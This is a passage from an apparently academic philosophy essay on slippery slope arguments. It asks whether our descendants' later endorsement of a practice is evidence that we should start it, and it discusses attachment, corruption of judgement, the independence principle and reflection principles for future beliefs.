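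Harman thinks the girl should wait and the parents should choose the implant, though she acknowledges that her view of deafness is controversial. She sets aside cases in which people's later gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes them content with terrible choices, or based on misleading evidence. She focuses on cases in which people are glad for good reasons and know all the relevant facts.

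She traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If someone reasonably believes that they will later reasonably prefer something, and that they won't then be in a worse position to judge facts or values, they should prefer it now. Some philosophers defend a similar principle for beliefs, on the ground that we should treat a future self as an expert if that self is at least as well placed to judge as we are now. Douglas treats descendants in much the same way.

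Harman argues that Reflection for Desires is false even if the principle for beliefs is true. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, but reasonable preferences don't always aim at what is best. A woman who had a child at fourteen may accept that things would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably prefer what happened, because she loves the child she has. Before she conceived, she had no child to love, so the same preference would have been unreasonable.

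The deaf child is a more extreme case. Early motherhood is at least good in one way for the woman's child, who would not otherwise have existed. The deaf child would have existed either way, so if deafness is considerably worse than hearing, as Harman assumes, his parents prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. Harman thinks this preference is reasonable too, because they love the person he has become.

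Harman thinks that self-endorsement, the fact that the girl would be glad whichever choice she made, shows that something has gone wrong in her reasoning but doesn't fully explain what. It would leave open the conclusion that both choices are reasonable, and Harman thinks that having a child at fourteen is not. The girl also can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her gladder. In a footnote, Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. Mary knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, but also that if she had one, she couldn't bear the thought of that child not existing. If she didn't have one, she would be glad of that too, but less intensely, because prudence arouses weaker feelings than love.

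Harman thinks future gladness about a choice is usually a good but defeasible reason to make it, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. It stops being a good reason if the gladness comes from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

### Descendants who owe their existence to the practice

In *The View from Here* (2013), Wallace explored how much of the past people have to affirm if they affirm what they love. Our attitude to the firefighters is what he calls conditional affirmation, because we affirm the rescue and not the fire. Affirming something unconditionally commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. *Can We Intend the Past?* describes this attitude as something like a willingness to bring those conditions about. On Wallace's account, the young mother affirms her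 child unconditionally, so she cannot regret on balance that she conceived him, although her decision was unjustified when she made it.

Wallace uses this point against Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandoning his family and becoming a great artist in Tahiti. As Wallace reads him, Williams thought that success justifies the painter's decision by making him unable to regret it. Wallace accepts that the painter can't regret it but denies that this justifies what he did. Carla Bagnoli and Véronique Munoz-Dardé doubt that Williams argued from what the painter can feel to what he was justified in doing. Whether or not Williams made this mistake, we would make it if we took descendants' inability to regret the first practice as proof that we should adopt it.

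Descendants may be unable to regret many of the practices that preceded them. Guy Kahane points out in *History and Persons* (2017) that even minor changes in history would have altered the later sequence of births. A practice that affects when people meet, move house or have children will therefore change who exists, and after several generations nearly everyone may owe their existence to it, including people it never directly affected. If they affirm themselves and their families unconditionally, they will affirm the practice too, however bad it was. Wallace similarly thinks that people in rich societies today who affirm their own worthwhile projects are committed to affirming the unjust history that made those projects possible.

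It isn't obvious that people must affirm every historically necessary condition of what they now affirm. A reviewer of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this idea controversial and complains that Wallace gives surprisingly little defence of it. Wallace has since granted that someone could coherently affirm the people she loves and take no view about how they came to exist, or even wish it had not happened that way. He says he was describing an attitude that many people will recognise in themselves, not one they must have. But if the attitude is merely common, descendants will often be glad of the first practice for reasons that have nothing to do with whether we should have adopted it.

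Attachment may not be the explanation. Setiya (2014), in *The Ethics of Existence*, describes a doctor's warning that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability. The child would have a good and happy life but would face hardships, and you have no urgent reason to conceive now. Setiya argues that once a child exists, we should often affirm even an ill-advised decision to have the child, because of the moral impact of the child's existence and not because of love. If he is right, asking outsiders who love none of the people concerned might not avoid the problem, because they might also have reason to affirm the decision.

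Still, people can be glad that a practice occurred and also condemn it. Presumably almost everyone alive today owes their existence to the slave trade, and most think it was a terrible wrong. Forecasting whether descendants will think we acted rightly is therefore more useful than forecasting whether they will wish we had acted differently.

Condemnation may also be more informative than approval. Jack Spencer argues in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission* (2021) that an impermissible option can be permissible given that someone takes it, but that the reverse is impossible. If descendants correctly judge that the first practice was wrong, given that we adopted it, then on Spencer's view we should not have adopted it. But if they correctly judge that it was permissible, given that we adopted it, it may still have been impermissible.

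### Replies to Harman

Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that Harman is wrong to blame attachment. Howard considers parents who justify a decision by predicting that their child will be glad of it, and she agrees that this reasoning can go badly wrong. A. J. Liebling wrote about an old clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father may well have foreseen this approval, but that did not make it permissible to break his son's legs. Yet Howard doesn't think later approval becomes worthless whenever a decision has changed what someone values. If it did, parents could not appeal to it even to defend piano lessons.

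Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only how the child will feel after one of the choices. She proposes that parents can justify a decision by predicting that the child will reasonably be glad of it, if the child would also reasonably have regretted the opposite decision. The deaf child would probably be glad either way, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard does not share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, and she leaves open which decision about the implant is right.

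Harman had already raised a possible problem for a principle like Howard's. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, and perhaps some kind of aversion could make it reasonable to regret a good one. A person might then be glad if she chose wrongly and regretful if she chose rightly, so comparing the two attitudes would mislead her. Harman was unsure whether such aversions exist. Howard replies that she sees nothing wrong with relying on them.

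To apply Howard's proposal to a slippery slope, we would need to know whether people who grew up without the first practice would regret that we had refused it. Opponents of the practice seldom predict this. If the United States had kept slavery, the people it enslaved would have had every reason to regret the decision. If we refused gene therapy, families with inherited diseases would have reason to regret that too. But their regret would mainly be evidence that gene therapy is good, and would support enhancement only indirectly.

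Harman discusses a more sweeping principle that Caspar Hare had pressed her on: nobody can justify an act by appealing to a fact that depends on doing it. If this were true, the Evidence Thesis would fail for every slope, because our descendants' choice of the further practice depends on our adopting the first one. Harman replies that the principle would miss some bad reasoning if reasonable aversions exist. The principle also seems too strict. A patient can reasonably choose an operation because she will be glad to be free of pain, even though she will be free of pain only if she has the operation.

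Philip Pettit objected that Harman had shown Reflection for Desires to fail only for preferences that come from love. Harman answered that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a version restricted to other cases. This seems too quick, because love explains why the principle fails in her main examples, and that explanation doesn't apply when nobody's attachments are involved. Few people are likely to love an archive of street recordings, so if descendants are glad to have one, it is probably because they find it useful.

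### Attachment without corruption

As far as Douglas can see, people who make slippery slope arguments can avoid his objection altogether only by adding that the first practice will corrupt our descendants. They can also avoid it by appealing to attachment. Harman's young mother is no worse a judge than she was before. She can see that it would have been better to wait, and she could sincerely advise another fourteen-year-old to wait. We would make a mistake only if we treated her gladness as a recommendation.

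Suppose our first practice is screening embryos for a fatal disease, and the further practice is selecting them for intelligence and appearance. Decades later, many people exist only because their parents used screening. They are well informed and think carefully. When critics propose abolishing embryo selection, these people feel that the critics wish they had never been born, and their parents feel the same, so they all defend selection and vote to extend it. Their loyalty to each other is reasonable. But none of these people exists yet, so we have no such loyalty to act on, and their vote is little evidence about whether we should start screening.

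Attachment can also affect what people believe. Harman describes an argument by deaf adults who are glad nobody cured them and think everyone should share this preference. They conclude that everyone should have had the same preference when these adults were babies, and that nobody should cure deaf babies now. Harman accepts that their preference about their own lives is reasonable but denies that it was reasonable before deafness had shaped who they are. If she is right, a natural inference can lead people from a reasonable preference to a mistaken moral belief. Descendants could make the same inference about the further practice without being worse judges in general. Their belief would be sincere, but we could explain it without supposing it was true, so attachment would be an undercutting defeater.

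In Douglas's model this defeater is limited because descendants choose the further practice before they have lived with it. Nobody yet owes their existence or character to that practice, so attachment to the first practice can affect the choice only if descendants see the two as closely connected. That is likely with embryo screening and embryo selection, but less likely with treating existing patients and then enhancing healthy people, although patients may feel loyal to the technology that cured them. Attachment is a more serious problem if we rely on what descendants think after living with the further practice for many years, even though that experience would otherwise make their opinion better evidence.

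### What the inference would establish

Even if the third step avoids these problems and succeeds, Douglas's third proposition is stronger than he needs. The normative premise is that we should not bring the further practice about, so he needs to show only that bringing it about would not be wrong. His proposition concerns whether we should bring it about. Our descendants could be right to enhance themselves even if we had no duty to help bring that about. Douglas could therefore rely on the weaker claim that their being right is evidence that we may bring the practice about.

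If our descendants' choice did refute the normative premise, we could no longer reject gene therapy on the ground that it will lead to enhancement. But gene therapy might still be wrong, for example because the early trials would expose children to serious risks. Even if enhancement is worth having, there might be a safer way to achieve it.

Howard makes a related point about one person's approval. If John will be glad that his friends gave him a surprise party, this may answer any complaint he could have about it, but it does not answer the complaint of his husband, Paul, who had planned to cook him a birthday dinner. Similarly, our descendants' approval could at most answer complaints they might make themselves. The children in the first gene therapy trials would have complaints of their own, and some might not live to see what their descendants chose.

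## What it means for a practice to corrupt descendants, and how to tell

Attachment can lead good judges to defend a practice that we would be wrong to start. Corruption is different because corrupted people either judge badly or fail to act on their judgement. Douglas defines it in passing as a process that "reduces epistemic status or overrides sincere normative beliefs". The definition is clear enough, but it is often hard to tell whether a practice would start such a process.

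### Worse judgement and overridden judgement

If the first practice makes descendants worse judges, they may sincerely believe that the further practice is right, but their belief is weak evidence that it is. If the first practice instead overrides their judgement, they adopt the further practice while believing they shouldn't, so their choice is weak evidence of what they believe.

People who act against their own judgement can still give good advice. A gambler who can't stay away from casinos may know better than anyone whether a town should license one, and if he advises against it, his own gambling is no reason to ignore him. Descendants in his position would adopt the further practice while condemning it, and their condemnation would be evidence against it. But if their judgement has become worse, neither their conduct nor their advice is much use.

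People often override their own moral judgement. In *Slippery Slopes, Moral Slides and Human Nature* (1995), Colwell argues that knowing where a line is doesn't stop people from crossing it. He was answering people who think that guidelines on voluntary euthanasia will hold because doctors are intelligent and know the limits. He cites a survey of doctoral students and academics in 99 American university departments, in which between 6 and 9 per cent of those who replied said they had direct knowledge of faculty members who had plagiarised or falsified data. Nearly all academics know this is wrong. The survey shows that people act against their moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that an earlier practice made them more likely to, which Douglas's definition requires.

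Douglas defines corruption in terms of a reduction in epistemic status, but elsewhere he describes corrupted descendants as our "epistemic inferiors", which is a different condition. Suppose forty years of gene therapy teach doctors a lot about genetic intervention, but also give them a professional pride that leads them to discount its risks. The pride makes them worse judges of enhancement than they would otherwise have been, but they may still be better judges than we are. The comparison with us matters more for the Evidence Thesis, so a practice can corrupt people to some extent without making their choice worthless as evidence.

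Corruption, like expertise, is also specific to particular questions. Nicotine may distort a smoker's view of tobacco without affecting his view of euthanasia. Someone who claims that a first practice corrupts people has to show that it damages their judgement about the further practice in particular.

### Cigarettes and addiction

Douglas's clearest example, which concerns a single person, is the argument that I should not smoke one packet of cigarettes because I would then become a regular smoker, and I should not bring that about. If I would become one, the best explanation is that tobacco is addictive. Addiction either clouds a smoker's judgement or makes him smoke against it, so the fact that I would keep smoking is no reason to think that I should. We can conclude this from what we know about nicotine, without first deciding whether smoking is a bad idea.

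In a footnote, Douglas cites two articles that cast doubt on whether addiction corrupts. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), modelled addicts as people who plan ahead consistently. In their model, past use of a drug increases what a person gains by taking more now, so someone could foresee the whole course of an addiction and still choose it. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu, in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006), rejected the claim that heroin addicts cannot consent to being prescribed heroin.

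Even if addicts choose rationally, their choice is a poor reason for anyone else to start. In Becker and Murphy's model, a regular smoker has a reason to light a cigarette that a non-smoker lacks, because he has smoked before. Similarly, the town needs an archive of recordings only because it has already put up cameras. If the model is right, the inference fails at the third step, which goes from what the later person should do to what we should bring about, and we can reject it without calling the smoker corrupt.

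### Looking for the best explanation

Douglas applies the same method to other slopes. He assumes the forecast is true, looks for the best explanation of why descendants would adopt the further practice, and considers whether that explanation implies that something impaired or overrode their judgement. If it does, the opponent of the first practice can reasonably add a premise about corruption.

He explains the camera case by saying that descendants would have learned the advantages of an archive, which counts against corruption. But he took the case from Eugene Volokh, who explained it differently. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh imagines a public in which 20 per cent want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras but no archive, and 60 per cent would like both. Three in ten of the 80 per cent who like cameras think a new system would cost too much. A proposal to build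 the whole system at once would therefore get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while a proposal for cameras alone would get 56 per cent and pass. A few years later, with the cameras paid for, a proposal to archive the recordings would get 60 per cent.

Nobody in this story learns anything about archives or becomes a worse judge of them. The 60 per cent who vote for the archive already approved of it in principle before the first camera went up. Their opinion may be worth something, but we could learn it from a poll today, so their later vote adds no evidence.

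Some critics of surveillance explain people's acceptance of it as a kind of corruption. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that a long series of small intrusions leaves people "gradually conditioned to being watched". It notes that people once thought closed-circuit television would be the death of privacy but now pass such cameras on any street. But people might also have stopped objecting because the harms they feared did not occur, so the loss of opposition is as consistent with learning as with conditioning.

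All three explanations predict an archive, so we can't tell from the forecast alone which is correct, but other observations could help. If people had learned from the cameras, those who favoured an archive should be able to point to cases that older recordings would have solved. If only the cost had changed, the share who approved in principle should have stayed at about 60 per cent. And if people had become numb to surveillance in general, they should also object less to kinds they couldn't have learned about from street cameras, such as the monitoring of private letters.

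Douglas's explanation of the gene therapy slope is less satisfactory. He suggests that descendants would adopt enhancement because technologies developed for therapy tend eventually to be adapted for enhancement. As he says, this has no bearing on corruption, because it leaves open why the adaptation happens. For the same reason it explains little, and his method requires the further step of saying why it happens. Perhaps doctors find that the treatments are safer than anyone expected. Or perhaps Berger and Gert, whom Colwell quotes, are right about the temptations of research. They thought a principled line could be drawn between curing disease and improving the species. But they predicted that researchers would overestimate their knowledge of the risks and use gene therapy when it was not justified, which would be corruption, at least among the researchers.

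People may also approve of a practice because it is legal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog post that reprints part of Volokh's article, describes an "is-ought heuristic" in which people conclude from the existence of a rule that the reasons for it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. A busy person may reasonably assume that legislators looked into the matter. But if descendants approve of enhancement because they took our decision to permit gene therapy as a sign that such interventions are acceptable, we can't treat their approval as independent support for that decision.

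Some advocates hope to change attitudes in this way. Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total ban on guns. He wrote that the only real justification for a ban on assault weapons was "to desensitize the public" in preparation for confiscation. If he was right about the effect, later support for confiscation would come partly from familiarity, and that part would have arisen whether or not confiscation was a good idea.

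### Euthanasia and certainty

Douglas reasons differently about the slope from voluntary euthanasia to involuntary euthanasia, the killing of patients who do not want to die. The forecast is that permitting the first will lead our descendants to permit the second. Nearly everyone on both sides of the debate is certain that involuntary euthanasia is wrong, so he finds it difficult to see how anyone could accept this forecast without assuming that voluntary euthanasia will corrupt our descendants. (The printed article has "voluntary euthanasia" as the practice we would lead them to, but the argument needs "involuntary", since voluntary euthanasia is the first practice.) Anyone who accepts the forecast has therefore already rejected the descendants' choice as evidence, and the Evidence Thesis would make no difference to the debate.

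This is still an inference to the best explanation, but it now rests mainly on the wrongness of the further practice. In the cigarette case, we know about a corrupting process and infer that the smoker's choice is poor evidence. We may have no idea what corrupted people in the euthanasia case, but we infer that something must have, because we know that the choice would be wrong.

There are a few possible explanations besides corruption. Doctors might kill patients they wrongly believed had consented, or a few officials might impose the practice on a public that hated it. But the first would be a factual mistake, and in the second the public would not have chosen the practice. If our descendants as a group knowingly decided to kill people who wanted to live, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

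The argument applies to only part of the euthanasia debate. Many opponents fear a slide to non-voluntary euthanasia, in which doctors kill patients who can't express a wish, such as people who are permanently unconscious. Thoughtful people already disagree about those cases, so we could not infer that our descendants had been corrupted just because they accepted euthanasia in some of them.

Douglas adds that if a practice is obviously wrong, the forecast is less credible, since we can hope that our descendants will recognise the wrong and abstain. So opponents of voluntary euthanasia have to explain why people would fail to see something so obvious. Once they name a process that could cause this failure, we can look for evidence of that process, and the claim of corruption no longer depends only on the verdict.

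### The circularity problem

Inferring that our descendants are corrupt from their moral verdicts is risky because anyone can do it. The preacher who warned that freeing the slaves would lead to Black governors and judges could have said that only a corrupted people would elect them. He may have been just as certain of his premise as we are that involuntary euthanasia is wrong. If we may always reason this way, we could never learn from our descendants' disagreement that we were wrong, because we could always treat it as a sign of their corruption.

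Forbidding any use of our own moral views would be no better. Descendants who torture children for entertainment might be calm and well informed and debate the matter freely, and we might find no drug, addiction or propaganda that explains why they approve of it. If we had to ignore our conviction that this is wrong, we might have to treat their approval as serious evidence.

Values can also enter the argument earlier, by shaping the forecast. Helgesson, Lynøe and Juth (2016), in *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments*, suggest that some people first decide that a practice is wrong and then come to believe that it will lead to disaster. They cite two surveys that asked Swedish physicians what would happen to trust in health care if the law allowed physician-assisted suicide or let doctors hasten the death of dying patients. Across the two surveys, 61 per cent (627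 physicians) said that their own trust would fall. Of these, 83 per cent also predicted that the public's trust would fall. Yet a survey of the Swedish public about assisted suicide suggested that trust would stay the same or rise.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that the physicians' values had probably influenced their predictions. The figures don't prove this. The surveys covered the physicians' attitudes to the two practices, but the argument depends on the assumption that those whose trust would fall thought the change was bad. A physician might also reasonably use her own reaction as a guide to other people's. Still, if values distort forecasts about trust, which researchers can measure, they probably distort forecasts about moral corruption at least as much. A person who dislikes a practice may predict, with no evidence except the dislike, that it will spread and that it will ruin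 the judgement of those who accept it.

### The independence principle

The same problem arises in the philosophy of disagreement, when two people reach different conclusions and each is tempted to treat the other's conclusion as proof of incompetence. David Christensen proposed a rule against this, the independence principle, which he defended in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). Under this principle, when I decide how far someone's opinion on a question should change my own, I must assess that person without relying on the reasoning that led me to my opinion.

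In his best-known example, two friends work out in their heads each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have equally good records at this sort of sum. The first can't dismiss the second's answer by reasoning that the share is $43, so he must have made a mistake. She could dismiss it if she had noticed that he was drunk.

In slippery slope cases, the principle would let us dismiss descendants' views because of addiction, propaganda or a financial stake, but not because they approve of something we have concluded is wrong. Under this principle, the preacher could not have used his opposition to Black governors as evidence that the people who elected them were corrupt. Douglas also could not infer corruption in the euthanasia case if his only ground was that the further practice is wrong.

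Thomas Kelly, who holds that the original evidence always counts, objects to the principle using the example of a Holocaust denier. The principle would require us to judge the denier's reliability without the overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened, although his failure to respond to that evidence is the best sign that he is unreliable. The same objection applies to descendants who torture children. Under the principle, we would have to ignore their approval of torture, which is the most striking thing we know about their moral judgement.

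Christensen has considered a similar difficulty. Suppose the friend at the restaurant announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the entire bill. Christensen thinks we can dismiss this answer without relying on our own division of the bill, because a share obviously can't exceed the total. The nearest equivalent in ethics may be to check how people judge undisputed questions. If descendants who approve of involuntary euthanasia also think it's fine to rob patients and lie to their families, we have a reason to distrust them that doesn't depend on our view of euthanasia.

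Adam Elga pointed out a limit to this kind of check in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected questions, such as whether human beings have souls. If Ann sets aside everything connected with the dispute, she has too little left to say whether Beth is a good judge. Descendants who have come to accept enhancement may likewise have changed their minds about disability, parenthood and what counts as a fair advantage.

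How much this matters depends on what we should do when we have no independent assessment. On a strict reading of the principle, we must take people's opinion seriously unless we have an independent reason to distrust them. On a more lenient reading, which is closer to Christensen's view, we need to move towards their opinion only as far as we have an independent reason to trust them. Descendants' experience gives us an independent reason to trust them, but only about objections that people can test by living with the first practice. If we reject the further practice on other grounds, the lenient reading lets us keep our view without claiming that descendants have been corrupted.

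In the euthanasia case, we may not need to claim corruption, because the reasons against killing people who want to live are already a rebutting defeater. A claim of corruption would matter in the gene therapy case, but we are too unsure about enhancement to infer corruption from the fact that descendants accept it. We therefore lose little by requiring independent evidence of corruption, because when we are confident enough to make that inference, we usually don't need it.

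This doesn't solve the preacher's problem, since he could have said that his own reasons were overwhelming. No rule about corruption can protect people from unjustified certainty. But he would at least have had to defend those reasons directly instead of appealing to the character of future voters.

### Why people might lose a distinction they can draw now

Some philosophers doubt that predictions of moral decline make sense. *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports Govert den Hartogh's objection that someone who predicts our values will change for the worse thinks the first practice is acceptable and the further one is not, and so can tell the two apart. He asks why we should expect to lose this ability. Den Hartogh and Hugh LaFollette suggest that people who find the prediction convincing usually already think something is wrong with the first practice, in which case they are assuming what they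 set out to prove.

The cigarette case is a partial answer. Smoking a single packet need not be wrong, but a person who knows enough about nicotine can predict that he will acquire a habit he now sees would be a mistake. Similarly, a driver who plans to drink can know at six o'clock that by midnight he will be unfit to drive but feel capable. We can foresee the loss of our own judgement when we know of a process that would cause it. The challenge is much more serious when nobody can identify the process.

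In other cases, the people who draw the distinction now will not be the ones who decide later. Volokh quotes a version of the challenge, that if we can stop now, we will also be able to stop in the future, and replies in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that "there's a different 'we' involved". Those who want cameras without an archive can draw that line, but they may lose the next vote to people who want it elsewhere. This reply defends slippery slope forecasts against the challenge, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement will become worse.

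*Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005) gives an example from the United States Supreme Court. In Griswold v. Connecticut (1965), the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because it violated the rights of married couples. During the oral argument, Justice White suggested that abortion was "a rather different problem from contraception". By 1972 the Court had extended the right to unmarried couples, and in 1973 it relied on both decisions to recognise a right to abortion, over White's dissent.

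The later judges still knew that marriage differs from other relationships, and contraception from abortion, but they had decided that these differences did not settle the legal question. Volokh notes that many people welcome the results, and that changes in social attitudes may have caused both the earlier and the later decisions. The history still shows that people can abandon a distinction they understand, but not whether those people were corrupt or had learned something.

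Bernard Williams described how people might gradually lose a distinction. His example, which *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes, comes from Nelson Goodman and concerns Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger who sold his own paintings as Vermeers. His forgeries got worse and worse, but experts kept accepting them because they compared each new picture with the paintings already attributed to Vermeer, which by then included his earlier forgeries. The experts could see how bad the latest ones were only after they removed all the forgeries from the comparison.

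Descendants might judge practices in the same way. They would compare embryo selection for intelligence with selection against mild illnesses, which they had already accepted after comparing it with selection against fatal ones. They might make each comparison carefully and honestly and still go wrong, because they could have inherited a faulty set of accepted cases without knowing it. Williams observes that after a number of steps, the original objections may "now seem misplaced".

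But the same process can correct a mistake. Someone who had never seen a Black judge might have found the first extraordinary and the tenth ordinary, because the set of familiar cases had improved. Who had painted the paintings was a fact that did not depend on how they looked to experts. In ethics we usually have nothing comparable, so we can't tell from the process alone whether people have lost a sound standard or given up a bad one.

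Douglas cites two articles that explicitly include a premise about corruption, Michael Clark's *Euthanasia and the Slippery Slope* (1998) and David Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope* (2001). Enoch answers the challenge by pointing out that people are imperfect at making and acting on even sound distinctions. He then argues that we are also bad at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so if we start using the good ones we will end up using the bad ones too, and it would be better to use none.

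Enoch uses a slippery slope argument to conclude that we should avoid such arguments altogether, as his title indicates. *Slipping on slippery slope arguments* (2020) rejects calls like this. One reason to resist Enoch's conclusion is that people handle some distinctions better than others. For example, they confuse safe and unsafe amounts of alcohol more easily than they confuse alcohol with arsenic. So a claim that descendants will lose a particular distinction should come with some evidence that people lose distinctions of that kind.

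### Tests that do not presuppose the verdict

Douglas offers no test for corruption beyond the search for the best explanation. Writers on other subjects have suggested methods for assessing moral judgements, which we could adapt. These methods concern how people reached a view, so in principle both sides could agree to use them before learning which side would benefit.

Williams's remark about objections that come to seem misplaced suggests asking whether descendants can still state those objections. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar test for political opponents, in which each side tries to present the other's case so well that listeners can't tell it from the real thing. Descendants who could do this for our view and still rejected it would have taken account of most of what we could tell them. However, people can state an objection accurately after they have stopped feeling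 its force. Colwell warns that desensitisation can go unnoticed, in which case descendants' own reports would not reveal it. Failing the test doesn't prove corruption either, since few people today could defend duelling as its supporters did, and that doesn't make them worse judges of it.

A view also deserves more trust if people can safely reject it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we are entitled to rely on an opinion only when others are free to contest it. If descendants would lose their jobs for criticising enhancement, their apparent agreement might be insincere, and even sincere supporters might never have heard a good argument against it. But free debate does not protect against a practice that people have grown used to, because nobody then wants to object.

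A financial stake is easier to detect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside moral judgements that people make when they stand to gain one way or the other. For the same reason, when clinics sell enhancement, we should give their endorsement of it less weight. This test can mislead, because people can benefit from something that is right. Patients gain from gene therapy, but that doesn't make their support less reasonable. The test also works badly when everyone in a society gains at the expense of outsiders, because no disinterested judges are left to consult.

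Those outsiders may be able to correct the error if others listen to them. Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied the British movement to abolish slavery, argues that power biases people's moral judgement and that protest by those they dominate can help correct it. So we should ask whether the people whom the further practice would burden have had a real part in the debate. Embryos, animals and unconscious patients can't take part, and people who have adapted to a burden may no longer complain of it. For example, someone whom the police have filmed since childhood may not know what it is like to have more privacy.

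The van Meegeren case suggests another test. The experts recognised the forgeries once they had removed the earlier ones from the comparison. Similarly, we could ask whether people who had lived with the first practice would still approve of the further one after giving up the first. Former smokers can tell us more about smoking than current smokers can, and emigrants from a heavily policed country may be able to say whether they miss the surveillance. But people who leave a practice often disliked it already, and they may adopt the opinions of their new neighbours. Some practices also can't be undone. A person whose parents selected her as an embryo can't find out how embryo selection looks to someone whose parents didn't use it.

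Although we can't yet put these questions to our descendants, we can put them to people who already live with the first practice elsewhere, and we can ask the same questions about ourselves. In 1845, the slave states punished people for publishing abolitionist opinions, slaveholders stood to lose a fortune, and Southern courts did not let enslaved people testify against whites. The society that the preacher feared, in which Black citizens would vote, hold office and argue in public, would have done better on all three counts. The comparison is closer for enhancement. Clinics would profit from it and many recipients could never reverse it, but critics could probably speak freely, and enhanced people could speak for themselves.

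## How much the evidence is worth when the practice shapes the judges

Checks of this kind will seldom settle whether a practice would corrupt our descendants. Usually some chance will remain that it would, and we will have to decide how much their choice is worth as evidence. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which one person expects her own opinions to change.

### Trusting a future self

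Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection in *Belief and the Will* (1984). It measures a person's confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If P₀ is her confidence now and P₁ is her confidence at some later time, Reflection requires that:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In other words, on the supposition that she will later be confident in A to degree r, she should already be confident in it to degree r. If she doesn't know what she will think, her confidence now should be the average of her possible later opinions, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. For example, if there is a 70 per cent chance that she will end up 90 per cent sure that genetic enhancement is permissible, and a 30 per cent chance that she will end up only 20 per cent sure, she should be 69 per cent sure today.

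Van Fraassen defended the principle by showing that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who violates it. The bookmaker offers that person a series of bets, called a Dutch book, that each seem fair at the time but together guarantee a loss.

If we owed our descendants this much trust, the Evidence Thesis would be far too weak. We would have to be certain of the further practice if we were certain that they would be, and no other reason could outweigh their opinion. But Reflection is too strong even when one person applies it to their own future beliefs. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent confident now.

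Briggs (2009) sets out Christensen's case alongside five others in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this, though you will remember that you have spaghetti for dinner 10 per cent of the time. Under Reflection, you should now be only 10 per cent confident that you are eating spaghetti. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, notes that many of the counterexamples need adjusting before they work against the principle, but accepts that people can violate it without being incoherent.

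### Discounting for expected error

Briggs repairs the principle by adding two conditions. Under Qualified Reflection, you should defer to your later opinion if you are certain that the evidence you receive will be true and that you will respond to it as you now think you should. The drug breaks at least one of these conditions, because it either makes you more confident than your evidence warrants or gives you false evidence.

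Hardly anyone can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for less ideal cases, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the confidence that your later evidence would support. Briggs illustrates the rule with Patrick Maher's example of Persi, an extremely persuasive magician. You are 90 per cent sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but you also know that once he tells you, you will believe him completely. Supposing that you will become certain it landed heads, you should now be 95 per cent confident that it did, a discount of 5 points, because there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly.

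The same calculation works for descendants. Suppose we learn that they will be 90 per cent sure that enhancement is permissible. Given this, we think there is a 60 per cent chance that their evidence supports that much confidence, and a 40 per cent chance that professional pride has misled them and their evidence supports only 40 per cent confidence. On average, then, they are overconfident by 20 points, so we should be 70 per cent sure.

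Ordinary mistakes are not always a reason to discount later judgments. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but is as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it. His expected error is zero, so he can take his later opinions at face value. Our descendants will certainly make mistakes, but whether to discount their judgments depends on whether the first practice would push those mistakes in one direction.

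In a variation on the drug case, Briggs supposes that you would be justified in believing you can fly if God descended from the clouds and told you so. The drug makes you believe that this has happened. How much your later belief should affect your confidence now depends on how likely you are to take the drug, compared with how likely God is to tell you that you can fly. If the two are equally unlikely, learning that you will be 99 per cent confident should make you about 50 per cent confident now.

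One of Briggs's examples resembles a slippery slope. An agnostic is deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors think people can choose what to believe. She expects that if she goes, she will come to believe in God. If she thinks the university will ruin her standards, her later belief gives her no reason to believe now. If she thinks it will teach her to recognise evidence she currently misses, she should move towards her later belief. If she expects some of both, she should give that belief some weight, but less. She can't tell which of these is right just from expecting to believe. Similarly, if we predict that people who have lived with gene therapy will accept enhancement, we can't tell from that alone whether they will have learned something.

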